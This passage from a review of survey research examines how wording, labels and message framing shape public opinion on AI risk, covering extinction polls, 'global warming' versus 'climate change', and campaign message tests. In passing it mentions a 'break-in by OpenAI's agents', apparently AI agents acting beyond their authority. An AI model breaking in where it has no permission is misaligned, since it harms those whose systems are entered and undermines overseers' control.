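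The Doomsday excerpts did make participants more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (about 37). The evidence was inconclusive on whether they also became more worried about losing control of AI. Perhaps the excerpts convinced them that AI was dangerous but not that it would escape control, or perhaps 97 people were too few to reveal a change.

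The Doomsday result is also less certain than the comparison of verbs, because the researchers compared the same people before and after reading, with no matching group that read a calmer version. The later questions about safety testing differed from the earlier ones, and everyone got them in the same order, so the questions may have caused some of the shift. The question about society was the same both times, which makes that result more convincing, though some participants may still have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

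Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text matters more than its style. They have good evidence that these changes of style made little immediate difference, but less evidence that substance caused the Doomsday effect, because those excerpts combined alarming claims with alarming phrases such as "the clock ticking". Separating the two would require giving another group the same warnings in dry, unemotional language.

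People in the FrameWorks Institute's focus groups seemed reassured on hearing that AI isn't conscious. This need not contradict Hou and colleagues' findings, because telling people that AI isn't conscious gives them a claim to accept or reject, whereas the word "thinks" may give them no new belief. People say a computer is thinking while they wait for a page to load, and few of them imagine that it has thoughts. Hou and colleagues also measured only the effects of a single reading session, and they allow that years of reading about machines that think could have a larger effect.

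Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. The Doomsday group used more human-like language the second time. The researchers call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor was only 2.671, and they call a similar factor, 2.893, weak in the next comparison. This result therefore supports only tentative conclusions.

### What people count as "AI"

People may picture a different machine when they hear "AI" than when they hear "automation". Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 2,000 Americans before ChatGPT existed. They randomly assigned each person one of four terms, "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics", and asked which of ten applications used that technology. Participants received no definition, so their choices give some indication of what they already took the terms to mean.

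The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that most people given the term "AI" said it was used in social robots (64 percent), virtual assistants such as Siri (63 percent), driverless cars (56 percent), smart speakers (55 percent) and autonomous drones (54 percent). Most did not pick Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon, though all of these used AI. People seem to have reserved "AI" for machines that talked to them or moved on their own.

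The term people were given made a statistically significant difference for nine of the ten applications, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. Only social robots were about equally likely to be picked under every term. Among people who spent a similar amount of time on the survey, those given "automation" picked about one more application than those given "AI".

Some apparent misunderstandings were probably carelessness. Of those given "robotics", 32 percent failed to pick industrial robots, even though the word itself refers to robots. People who rushed through the survey, or left it open for hours, were more likely to miss answers like this. Treating every unticked box as a belief would therefore overstate the confusion.

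Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether the term affected people's opinions by asking whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. On average, 82 percent agreed, and the term made no detectable difference. People can therefore associate two words with different machines and still give the same answer about how to treat them. But the statement was so mild that it left little room for disagreement. A question about banning robots or banning AI might have produced a larger gap.

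Unlike most studies of labels, their experiment measured part of what people understood by a term. Someone who thought of driverless cars when she heard "AI" in 2018 could easily have taken "AI safety" to mean preventing crashes. Today she might think first of a chatbot and what it says to children. To find out what "AI safety" suggests now, researchers would have to run the experiment again, preferably with the full phrase.

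*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the name given to a system changes how people see it. In the first study, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". They rated how complex, controllable, familiar, competent and human-like the system was, and whether it could do tasks such as diagnosing illness better than a person.

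In a second study, 622 people read a short story about a worker named Chris. In some versions, "an algorithm" or something with another name decided which machine part he should check. In others, it judged his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. One group read that a human manager made the decision. Everything else about the job stayed the same. The researchers found that the name affected how people perceived the decision-maker, for example how complex it seemed, and how they judged it, for example how much they trusted it.

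These effects are plausible for people who know almost nothing about a system except its name. If someone reads only that "a robot" has judged Chris's calls, the name is most of their evidence about how the system works. They may also infer different things from "a robot" than from "a statistical model", since a robot normally has a body and a statistical model doesn't. They would probably rely on the name less if they knew how often the system made mistakes.

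The study may also exaggerate how much a name matters in ordinary reading. Langer and colleagues excluded people who couldn't remember which term they had seen (24 of the 722 in the second study). That makes sense for testing the effect of a name people have noticed, but someone skimming a news article may not register whether it says "algorithm" or "AI". The researchers also asked participants to explain the term in their own words, but left those answers out of the published results and offered them on request.

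### "Global warming" and "welfare"

Experiments on older political topics have found larger effects than most of the AI studies have. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, asked 2,267 American adults whether they thought the world's temperature had been changing over the past 100 years. They randomly assigned each person a version of the question that used either "global warming" or "climate change". The table shows the share who thought it had been changing, including those who were unsure but leaned that way.

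| Group | "Global warming" | "Climate change" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 67.7% | 74.0% |
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% |
| Independents | 69.5% | 74.0% |
| Others | 68.3% | 77.1% |

The difference among Republicans was large enough that a journalist could have reported either that most believed in the phenomenon or that most did not, depending on which version the journalist saw. The change in wording also narrowed the gap between the parties from 42.9 to 26.2 percentage points. The differences among independents and others were too small to rule out chance. Democrats' answers may have varied little because so many already believed that there was little room for an increase, or because they held firmer views.

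Schuldt and colleagues think the two terms bring different things to mind. A snowstorm seems to count against "global warming" but fits easily with "climate change". They also cite evidence that "global warming" more strongly suggests human causes, which many conservatives doubted. They searched the websites of 26 think tanks and found more pages with "global warming" than with "climate change" at 9 of the 12 conservative ones, and the reverse at 10 of the 14 liberal ones. The conservative writers may have found "global warming" easier to discredit, but page counts can't establish why they chose it.

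The experiment changed the question as well as the name. The "global warming" version asked whether the temperature had been "going up", while the "climate change" version asked whether it had been "changing". Someone who thought the world was cooling could therefore answer no to the first and yes to the second without contradicting themselves.

The researchers acknowledge that global warming and climate change are technically different. They doubt that this explains the effect, because it was no larger among educated people, who would be more likely to know the difference. But people with less education can also notice that "going up" is a more specific claim than "changing". So some of the 16-point gap among Republicans could come from people correctly answering two different questions, though the published averages don't show how much.

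Later experiments seemed to give inconsistent results. Schuldt and two other colleagues repeated the comparison with a nationally representative sample, which the first experiment lacked, and again found that Americans doubted "global warming" more than "climate change". The effect therefore seems real, but its size in one survey does not reliably predict its size in another.

The same problem arises when speakers compare "extinction from AI" with a milder phrase such as "serious harm from AI". If more people agree that AI could cause serious harm, that may be simply because the claim is weaker.

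The word "welfare" produced an even larger difference. The General Social Survey asked some Americans whether the country spent too little on "welfare" and others whether it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Kenneth Rasinski reported in 1989 that in the mid-1980s, between 20 and 25 percent said "too little" for welfare, compared with 63 to 65 percent for assistance to the poor. Researchers often treat these as an unpopular and a popular name for the same policy.

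The political scientists Gregory Huber and Celia Paris questioned that assumption by asking people what the terms covered, and found that many Americans thought they referred to different programmes. Someone may think of monthly cash payments when she hears "welfare" and include soup kitchens when she hears "assistance to the poor". She could then want more spent on one than on the other because of the programmes she has in mind, even if the tone of the names doesn't affect her. Researchers studying AI terms would also need to ask what people had in mind before concluding that they liked the same thing less under another name.

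### "AI safety" against "AI security"

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to see either "AI safety" or "AI security", although the British government changed its institute's name from the first to the second partly on a guess about what people expected. There also seems to be no published test of how many people interpret "AI safety" as a call to stop AI. The UK pilot doesn't answer either question, because it had no "AI security" version and told participants what "AI safety" meant.

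Polls offer some indirect evidence. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey that mostly asked American voters to choose between two policies. Among 1,007 likely voters, 66 percent chose mandatory standards for the most advanced AI models, including "safety and security measures", and 21 percent chose a ban on more powerful systems. Voters can evidently tell such measures from a ban when a pollster describes both, but many might still assume that an organisation with "AI safety" in its name wants a ban.

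Gallup's question is even harder to use for this purpose. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80 percent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Because the question combines safety with security and presents slower development as a possible drawback, it can't show which word people found more appealing, or whether they would have connected safety with slowing down on their own.

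A researcher could test the effect of a name directly and fairly cheaply. She could tell one group about an "AI Safety Institute" and another about an "AI Security Institute", without describing either, and ask both groups what they thought the institute did and then whether they approved of it. She could then give everyone the same account of its work and repeat the questions. If the first answers differed and the later ones did not, the name would have affected what people expected of the institute but not what they thought of its work.

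## How question wording changes measured opinion about AI risk

In April 2023, about 4 percent of US adults considered AI the single most likely cause of human extinction, according to *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023). Less than two months later, 59 percent agreed with the CAIS statement (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Rethink Priorities ran both surveys, recruiting people through Prolific and adjusting the answers to match the US population. The release of the CAIS statement between the surveys may have changed some minds, but most of the gap probably comes from the questions. Someone who thinks nuclear war is the most likely cause of extinction can still want governments to reduce the risk from AI.

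The table compares these results with others. The older ones, from 2023 and 2024, come from Rethink Priorities, Monmouth University and the polling firm YouGov. They are out of date, because AI systems were much weaker then and fewer people had heard warnings about them. The 2026 figures come from three American polls. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes one for the magazine The Argument, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports one that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico. The latest is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

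| Question | Answer format | Sample | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence? | Degrees of worry | 805 US adults (Monmouth) | January 2023 | 55% worried |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race? | Degrees of concern | 20,810 US adults (YouGov) | 2023 | 46% concerned |
| Most likely cause of human extinction? | One choice from a list | 2,444 US adults (Elsey and Moss) | April 2023 | 4% chose AI |
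| How likely is extinction from AI? | Degrees of likelihood | The same 2,444 | April 2023 | At least moderately likely: 9% (within 10 years), 22% (within 50) |
| Agree with the CAIS statement? | Agree to disagree | 2,407 US adults (Rethink Priorities) | June 2023 | 59% agreed |
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100? | A percentage | The same 2,407 | June 2023 | Median about 15%, most common answer about 1% |
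| Most likely causes of human extinction? | Up to three choices from a list | British adults (YouGov) | 2023 | 17% chose AI |
| Most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years? | Three answers in people's own words | 1,452 British adults (Rethink Priorities) | July–August 2024 | 9% mentioned AI |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | Likely or not | 3,008 US registered voters (Jain) | May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
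| How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | Levels of risk | 2,064 US adults (The Blaze) | September 2026 | 63% at least moderate, including 17% almost certain |
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival? | Degrees of concern | US adults (Quinnipiac University Poll) | September 2026 | 73% concerned |

### Worry, concern and belief

A person can be concerned about something without expecting it to happen. Elsey and Moss pointed out that people could answer YouGov's question by thinking about how likely the end of the human race was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. A father who puts the chance at 1 percent might still be "very concerned" because his children would die. His neighbour might think it quite likely but say she isn't concerned because she can't do anything about it.

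Elsey and Moss therefore asked about worry and likelihood separately. In their survey, 72 percent of US adults worried only a little or not at all, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI. That question covered every kind of harm, so the share who regularly worried about extinction must have been smaller than the remaining 28 percent. Although nearly half of Americans said they were concerned about the end of the human race, few of them seem to have worried about it regularly.

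Worry also correlated more strongly with expecting net harm from AI than with expecting extinction. Elsey and Moss suggest that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than everyone dying. If so, worry about AI could rise a good deal even if beliefs about extinction stayed the same.

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of AI opinion research. What people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and neither translates directly into what they do. In Jain's poll, for example, 27 percent of voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two issues.

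The headline on Jain's article says these voters "don't care", but the result doesn't show that. They were allowed to name only two issues, so a voter who can't pay her rent may put prices first whatever she thinks about AI. Others may expect extinction in a hundred years or doubt that any politician could prevent it. Jain's own explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their lives.

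Quinnipiac's 73 percent is higher than YouGov's 46 percent, but Quinnipiac asked about a less extreme outcome. It asked whether people were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while YouGov asked about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race". A threat to human survival may not end in extinction, so more people can reasonably be concerned about one. Public warnings by AI researchers and the break-in by OpenAI's agents also came between the two polls, so nobody can say how much of the 27-point gap is due to the wording.

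When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm, so the 73 percent figure does not show that people fear a takeover by AI.

### Agreeing with a statement and choosing a cause

Respondents can agree with the CAIS statement without giving up another priority, saying how likely extinction is or supporting any particular law. People also tend to agree with survey statements, especially on subjects they haven't thought much about. In a later survey, the most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems mattered more.

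In the June 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities asked people both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it, in random order. Almost the same share agreed (59 percent) as supported it (58 percent). But 26 percent disagreed while only 22 percent opposed it, and more people were neutral about supporting it. Some people may have thought the statement was wrong without minding if governments acted on it.

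Even polls on the same claim can get different results. In August 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 70 percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Kiderült, mennyire rettegnek az emberek a mesterséges inelligenciától* (2023), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. This is 11 points more than Rethink Priorities found. YouGov drew its 1,001 respondents from its own panel, and the poll's answer options or earlier questions may also have differed from those of Rethink Priorities.

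When people have to choose a single cause of extinction, they weigh AI against dangers they know better. In Elsey and Moss's survey, 42 percent chose nuclear war. The format also hides everyone's second choice, as Rethink Priorities (2023) acknowledged when discussing the results. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose nuclear war and the other 40 choose climate change. AI would get 0 percent, even if all 100 ranked it second and considered it a serious possibility.

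The choice also doesn't measure how likely people think extinction is. Someone who believes humanity will almost certainly survive can still pick AI as the most likely cause of extinction, and a respondent who gives AI a 20 percent chance of killing everyone may pick nuclear war because they give that 25 percent.

### Choosing from a list and answering unprompted

In Britain, 17 percent chose AI when YouGov offered a list of possible causes of extinction, but only 9 percent mentioned it when Rethink Priorities asked people to think of three causes themselves. The list probably reminded some people of AI, as Anthropic's list of harms did with job loss. Rethink Priorities also suggests that some people think of AI but don't mention it because they might look silly, and that a list makes AI seem an acceptable answer.

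YouGov's respondents, who chose from a list, seem to have picked about two causes each on average, while nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey, which had no list, named three. The extra answers should have raised the shares for most causes. Climate change's share was indeed higher without the list, at 58 percent compared with 38 percent. But people named AI less often without the list, even though they gave more answers, which suggests that the list prompted people to choose it. Still, the surveys were about a year apart and used different panels.

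An earlier test by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, found similarly low figures. Without prompting, about 7 percent of Americans and 11 percent of Dutch people mentioned AI among their top three causes of extinction.

Elsey and Moss tried a different way of detecting embarrassment. They asked Americans to guess what percentage of other people thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13 percent, while 9 percent said they thought so themselves. People may have attributed to others a belief they were unwilling to admit, or they may simply have guessed too high.

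### Time horizons and percentages

When Elsey and Moss extended the period in their question from 10 years to 50, giving AI more time to cause extinction, the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely rose from 9 to 22 percent. They report that 44 percent had called extinction very or somewhat likely when YouGov asked a similar question with no time limit. Some of those people may have been thinking of the distant future. The answer labels also differed, and people may call something "somewhat likely" more readily than "moderately likely".

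When a survey asks for a percentage, the result also depends on how the answers are summarized. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities found that the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 percent, the median was about 15 percent and the mean was 26 percent. The same set of answers can produce all three figures. If five people say 1, 1, 15, 40 and 73 percent, the most common answer is 1, the middle answer is 15 and the average is 26. A writer could make the public look calm by reporting only the most common answer, or frightened by reporting only the average.

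Percentages can also make people seem less dismissive than words do. In Rethink Priorities' April survey, about 66 percent called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, only about 13 percent gave a probability of exactly zero. The June question covered a longer period, which explains some of the difference, but many people would probably also call a 1 percent chance "not at all likely". Rethink Priorities warns that people may not fully grasp what the percentages they give imply.

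### Polls about pausing or slowing AI

Wording matters just as much when a poll asks what to do about AI. After the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023, YouGov asked about a pause in three different ways and found 58 to 61 percent support and 19 to 23 percent opposition. At least one version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Elsey and Moss instead told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed it and that others disagreed. They found 51 percent support and 25 percent opposition.

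They think their more neutral wording may explain the lower support. This is possible, but one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still got 60 percent, so mentioning the other side doesn't seem to have been enough to lower support by nine points. Not mentioning the large number of signatories may have contributed, as may the different panels and answer options.

Adding a condition to a proposed pause can make it harder to reject. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on the development of advanced AI until it was proven safe. Respondents who say no may feel that they are accepting AI that hasn't been proven safe, even if their real objection is that such proof is impossible. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, which is a different policy from a pause.

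Of two polls from September 2026, the one that offered "slow down" as an option found less support for stopping AI development. In the Public First poll, 48 percent of Americans wanted to pause AI development, 31 percent wanted to continue and 22 percent didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. When a poll offers only "pause" and "continue", some people who want slower progress probably choose "pause" because neither option fits their view. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published the same month, likewise says that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

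People can also think AI is developing too fast but oppose a slowdown, perhaps because they expect China to carry on. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the speed was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* (Vox) reported that in August 2023, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Because the two polls asked different questions, the drop from 72 to 64 percent does not mean that caution declined by eight points.

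Some questions give people reasons along with the options. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to manage potential risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The result doesn't show how many would accept a slowdown, because a voter can want a company to test its models carefully and also to release them next month.

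### Wording experiments with AI researchers

The polls above differ in their samples and dates as well as their questions. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, could isolate the wording better in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, because it assigned versions of some questions at random. It asked how likely each of the following was:

- Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment: median 5 percent.
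- Future AI advances cause such an outcome within the next 100 years: median 5 percent.
- Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes such an outcome: median 10 percent.

The question about control got the highest median even though it covers fewer cases. If humanity dies out because it can't control AI, AI has caused its extinction. But AI could also cause extinction in other ways, for example by helping a terrorist design a virus, so the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so none of them gave contradictory answers. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

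The medians exaggerate the difference somewhat. People like round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when fairly few people change their answers. The averages were closer, at about 16 and 19 percent. All three versions also covered disempowerment, so a journalist who reports that researchers saw "a 5 percent chance of extinction" leaves out part of the question.

YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, fewer than the 46 percent who were concerned in 2023 that AI would. AI is a technology, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The two surveys had different samples, which might explain the gap, but perhaps people also find "a technology" too vague to picture.

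Wording had a much larger effect on when researchers surveyed by AI Impacts expected machines to replace human labour. AI Impacts asked some of them when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. The forecasts were 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too.

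The researchers who forecast when occupations would become fully automatable had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. This may have reminded them of obstacles they wouldn't have thought of when imagining "tasks". The earlier questions could therefore have had as much effect on their forecasts as the definition. Quoting only 2047 or only 2116 makes these researchers' views seem more settled than they were.

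### Fixed dates and fixed probabilities

Forecasting questions come in two common formats. In the fixed-date format, respondents give the probability that something happens by a given year, such as 2100. In the fixed-probability format, they give the year by which the probability reaches a given level, such as 50 percent. A person with consistent beliefs should give compatible answers in both formats, but AI Impacts has found that researchers forecast later dates in the fixed-date format.

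Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both formats in a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. The survey asked when AI systems would have subjective experience, meaning the capacity to perceive and feel things from a point of view. Each person answered in one format. Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a probability curve to each person's answers to compare the two formats.

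They found no significant difference between the formats in the median forecasts. However, the medians of the original answers were less consistent. Members of the public gave a 60 percent chance by 2100 when the dates were fixed, but expected the chance to reach 90 percent by 2075 when the probabilities were fixed.

Dreksler and colleagues noted that the dates were probably so early because people couldn't answer "never" to the fixed-probability question. When asked directly, members of the public gave a median chance of 25 percent that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes this thinks there is at most a 75 percent chance that it ever will. There is no year by which she thinks the chance will reach 90 percent, but she had to name one.

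The study was not about extinction, and answers about extinction could be more sensitive to the question format. Being unable to answer "never" would probably cause even more problems in a question about extinction, since many people think AI will never kill everyone.

### Quoting a poll

A person who quotes a poll should give the question's wording along with the number, and the answer options if they affect what the number means. According to The Blaze, 17 percent of Americans answering the Public First question thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate risk. From the same answers, a reporter could accurately write that 17 percent thought destruction was almost certain, 37 percent saw at least a significant risk, or 63 percent saw at least a moderate one.

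Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the largest figure and described the answers as fear. But someone can see a moderate risk without being afraid, and the poll didn't define "moderate", so one person might mean a 5 percent chance and another 40 percent.

Citing a poll result by source and percentage alone can be ambiguous. In Monmouth's January 2023 poll, 55 percent of Americans were worried about a threat to the human race from AI, and 55 percent also favoured a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

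The same Monmouth poll also found that only 9 percent expected AI to do more good than harm. When Elsey and Moss asked a similar question about two months later, 48 percent did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Elsey and Moss suspected might make people imagine something hostile. Elsey and Moss also offered more answer options, so people who expected slightly more good than harm did not have to choose between a firm "more good" and "equal". In Monmouth's poll, 46 percent chose equal amounts of good and harm, compared with 19 percent in theirs. Readers who see the results without the questions could mistake the difference for a sudden rise in optimism.

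Comparisons over time need the same wording at both dates. In May 2023, Quinnipiac found that 54 percent of Americans thought AI would threaten humanity and 31 percent thought it would help, as The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reported. The 54 percent is not comparable with Quinnipiac's 73 percent in 2026, because Quinnipiac asked people in 2023 to choose between a threat and a benefit, and in 2026 asked how concerned they were. Quinnipiac did repeat one question within 2026, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers had changed little since March. YouGov reported in 2025 that concern about AI causing the end of the human race had increased since March of that year. This is better evidence of a change in opinion than the two Quinnipiac figures, because YouGov asked about the same concern each time.

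## Experiments that compare whole messages about AI risk

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have compared messages about AI risk that differ in more than wording. The messages vary in which danger they cover and in whether they describe it, tell a story or quote experts. In two studies that asked which danger would move people to act, extinction ranked last. Researchers who measured concern instead found that warnings of catastrophe do have an effect.

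### Eighteen messages about six dangers

In October 2025, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition or contact their local representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports the results. The researchers tested three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk.

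The experiment used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each participant saw four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and chose the most and the least compelling. Participants did this 15 times with different sets, so they each saw every message a little over three times on average. A message's score rises when people choose it as most compelling and falls when they choose it as least compelling. If they choose it equally often as both, it scores about zero.

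If people had to rate 18 worrying messages from 1 to 7, many would give nearly all of them a 5 or a 6, and the researchers would learn little. MaxDiff deals with this weakness of ratings by making people choose between messages. The researchers also kept the messages to a similar length, so that no theme could win just by being quicker to read.

Messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also did very well and scored about equally. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average score. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that it did worst "across all demographics", which slightly overstates their results. It came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people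 aged 18 to 24.

A ranking like this can't show how much two messages would differ in practice. Suppose a leaflet about jobs would get 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would get 10. If most people found the jobs message slightly more compelling when they saw both, the extinction message would score much lower despite bringing in nearly as many signatures. Everyone in the study saw messages, so the results can't show whether the existential-risk messages made people more willing to act than they already were. Trippenbach and colleagues call these messages "ineffective", but their method shows only that people preferred the others.

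Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One of the mental health messages was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It did so badly that it pulled the average for mental health down from about zero. A single poor message could have lowered the average for existential risk in the same way, though probably not enough to explain why that theme came last.

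The researchers varied the approach as well as the theme. Some messages described a risk, while others told a story or pointed out that many people agreed. Describing the risk worked best for messages about jobs and children, but the theme mattered more than the approach. This suggests that campaigners who want signatures should choose a theme before they refine the wording. The researchers did not test several wordings of the same claim, so the results don't show that wording is unimportant.

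### Social Change Lab's trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, also wanted to know why many people worry about AI but few act, which it called a "mobilization gap" in a funding proposal on Manifund. It planned to give randomly chosen groups different arguments and measure both what people said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign.

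A trial in March 2026 tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British adults. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, a Truthout article that includes the trial organiser's own account, lists environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction caused by superintelligent AI among the arguments. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

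Social Change Lab seems to have set the best result to 100 and scaled the others to match, since the winning argument scored exactly 100. The scores are not percentages of people. Extinction scored above 0, so the bottom of the scale must lie below its result, and may represent people's willingness to act without any argument. If so, the argument about extinction raised willingness about a seventh as much as the one about the environment. But the index doesn't show how large either effect was. Environmental damage would score 100 whether it made an extra 20 people in 100 willing to act or only two.

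More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a promise to sign, though it takes little effort for someone already answering a survey. The overall figure doesn't show which arguments produced the signatures. If Social Change Lab divided people evenly, about 315 read each argument. With groups of that size, chance alone could make the share who signed differ by nearly seven percentage points between two arguments.

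Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. A data centre could easily make people angry because a named company wants to build it, it may take water that residents need, and a council can refuse permission. But the experiment randomly assigned which argument people read, not how angry they felt. People who already distrusted technology companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign, so making a message angrier might not bring in more signatures.

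Seeing AI as a threat is also different from being willing to act. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Someone can fear armed drones and still do nothing, perhaps because residents can stop a building with a petition more easily than they can stop a weapons programme.

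### Why the rankings differ

The two groups of researchers agree about extinction but not about jobs.

| Danger | Trippenbach and colleagues (United States) | Social Change Lab (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | Not among the themes | 100 |
| Jobs | Highest | 58 |
| Relationships | Not a separate theme | 38 |
| Extinction or existential risk | Lowest | 14 |

Messages about jobs may have done best in the American study partly because it included none about the environment. If it had included some on electricity bills and water, those about jobs might have come second. The countries differed too, and Trippenbach and colleagues think that inflation and the cost of living made job losses feel especially immediate to Americans.

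Their focus groups suggest another reason. Participants cared a good deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics. They often saw it as their responsibility to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way could find the jobs message the most compelling and still respond by retraining rather than taking political action. The same attitude might explain why the jobs message did less well in Britain, even though Social Change Lab notes that job losses are the harm people most often mention unprompted.

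The finding that extinction messages came last is more convincing because it appeared in two countries and with two methods. But the researchers may have written weaker messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues argue at length that warnings of extinction run into psychological barriers, and they present their test as confirmation. Someone who expects a message to fail can easily write a dull version of it by accident. A fairer test would have campaigners write the messages they believe in.

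### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other worries

Critics of extinction warnings often say that they distract the public from harm that AI is already doing. The FrameWorks Institute, for example, treats fears of an AI takeover as a distraction. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits.

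The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, people remained more worried about the immediate harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction argument, but they don't address another version, which is about things that really are limited, such as a minister's time or the length of a news programme. If a government devotes its one AI bill to preventing takeover, it may leave out discrimination, even if voters care about both.

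Their results are also consistent with the poor performance of extinction messages in the other studies. A warning can make someone more concerned about extinction without making it her greatest concern or giving her reason to think her signature would help. The headlines could therefore have changed what people worried about, even though the campaign messages did not address what worried them most.

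### Stories with a human face

People often respond more strongly to one victim than to many. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test of this idea in which 1,794 participants read short stories about harm from AI. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT in June 2023 and edited them to match in length and tone, so that they differed mainly in the feature being tested. They concluded that vivid stories may be effective at drawing attention to AI risks, particularly when the stories show a person harmed by AI.

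The researchers did not claim that more concern is always better. They suggested that the television series *Chernobyl* may have changed people's views of nuclear power too much. A story can make a danger seem more likely just by making it easy to picture.

The American study does not necessarily contradict this, although its one-line story about the therapist did badly. The narrator has no name or history, and it is hard to make readers care about someone in 14 words. The story also had to compete with messages about children and jobs. Finally, the studies measured different things, and a story can increase concern without being the message that people find most compelling.

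Extinction is particularly hard to turn into a story about one person. A vivid example makes a claim easier to understand by making it narrower. For instance, a writer could describe a nurse who dies from a virus that an AI system designed. Readers would understand that the danger was death and not unemployment, but they might picture a terrible epidemic with many survivors. They might also dismiss the whole risk because they thought a laboratory would have noticed that virus in time.

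### An evening at Harvard

Most message tests last minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a much longer event, a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk from AI. The event was part of a series of science book talks at Harvard University, and the researchers matched the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after it.

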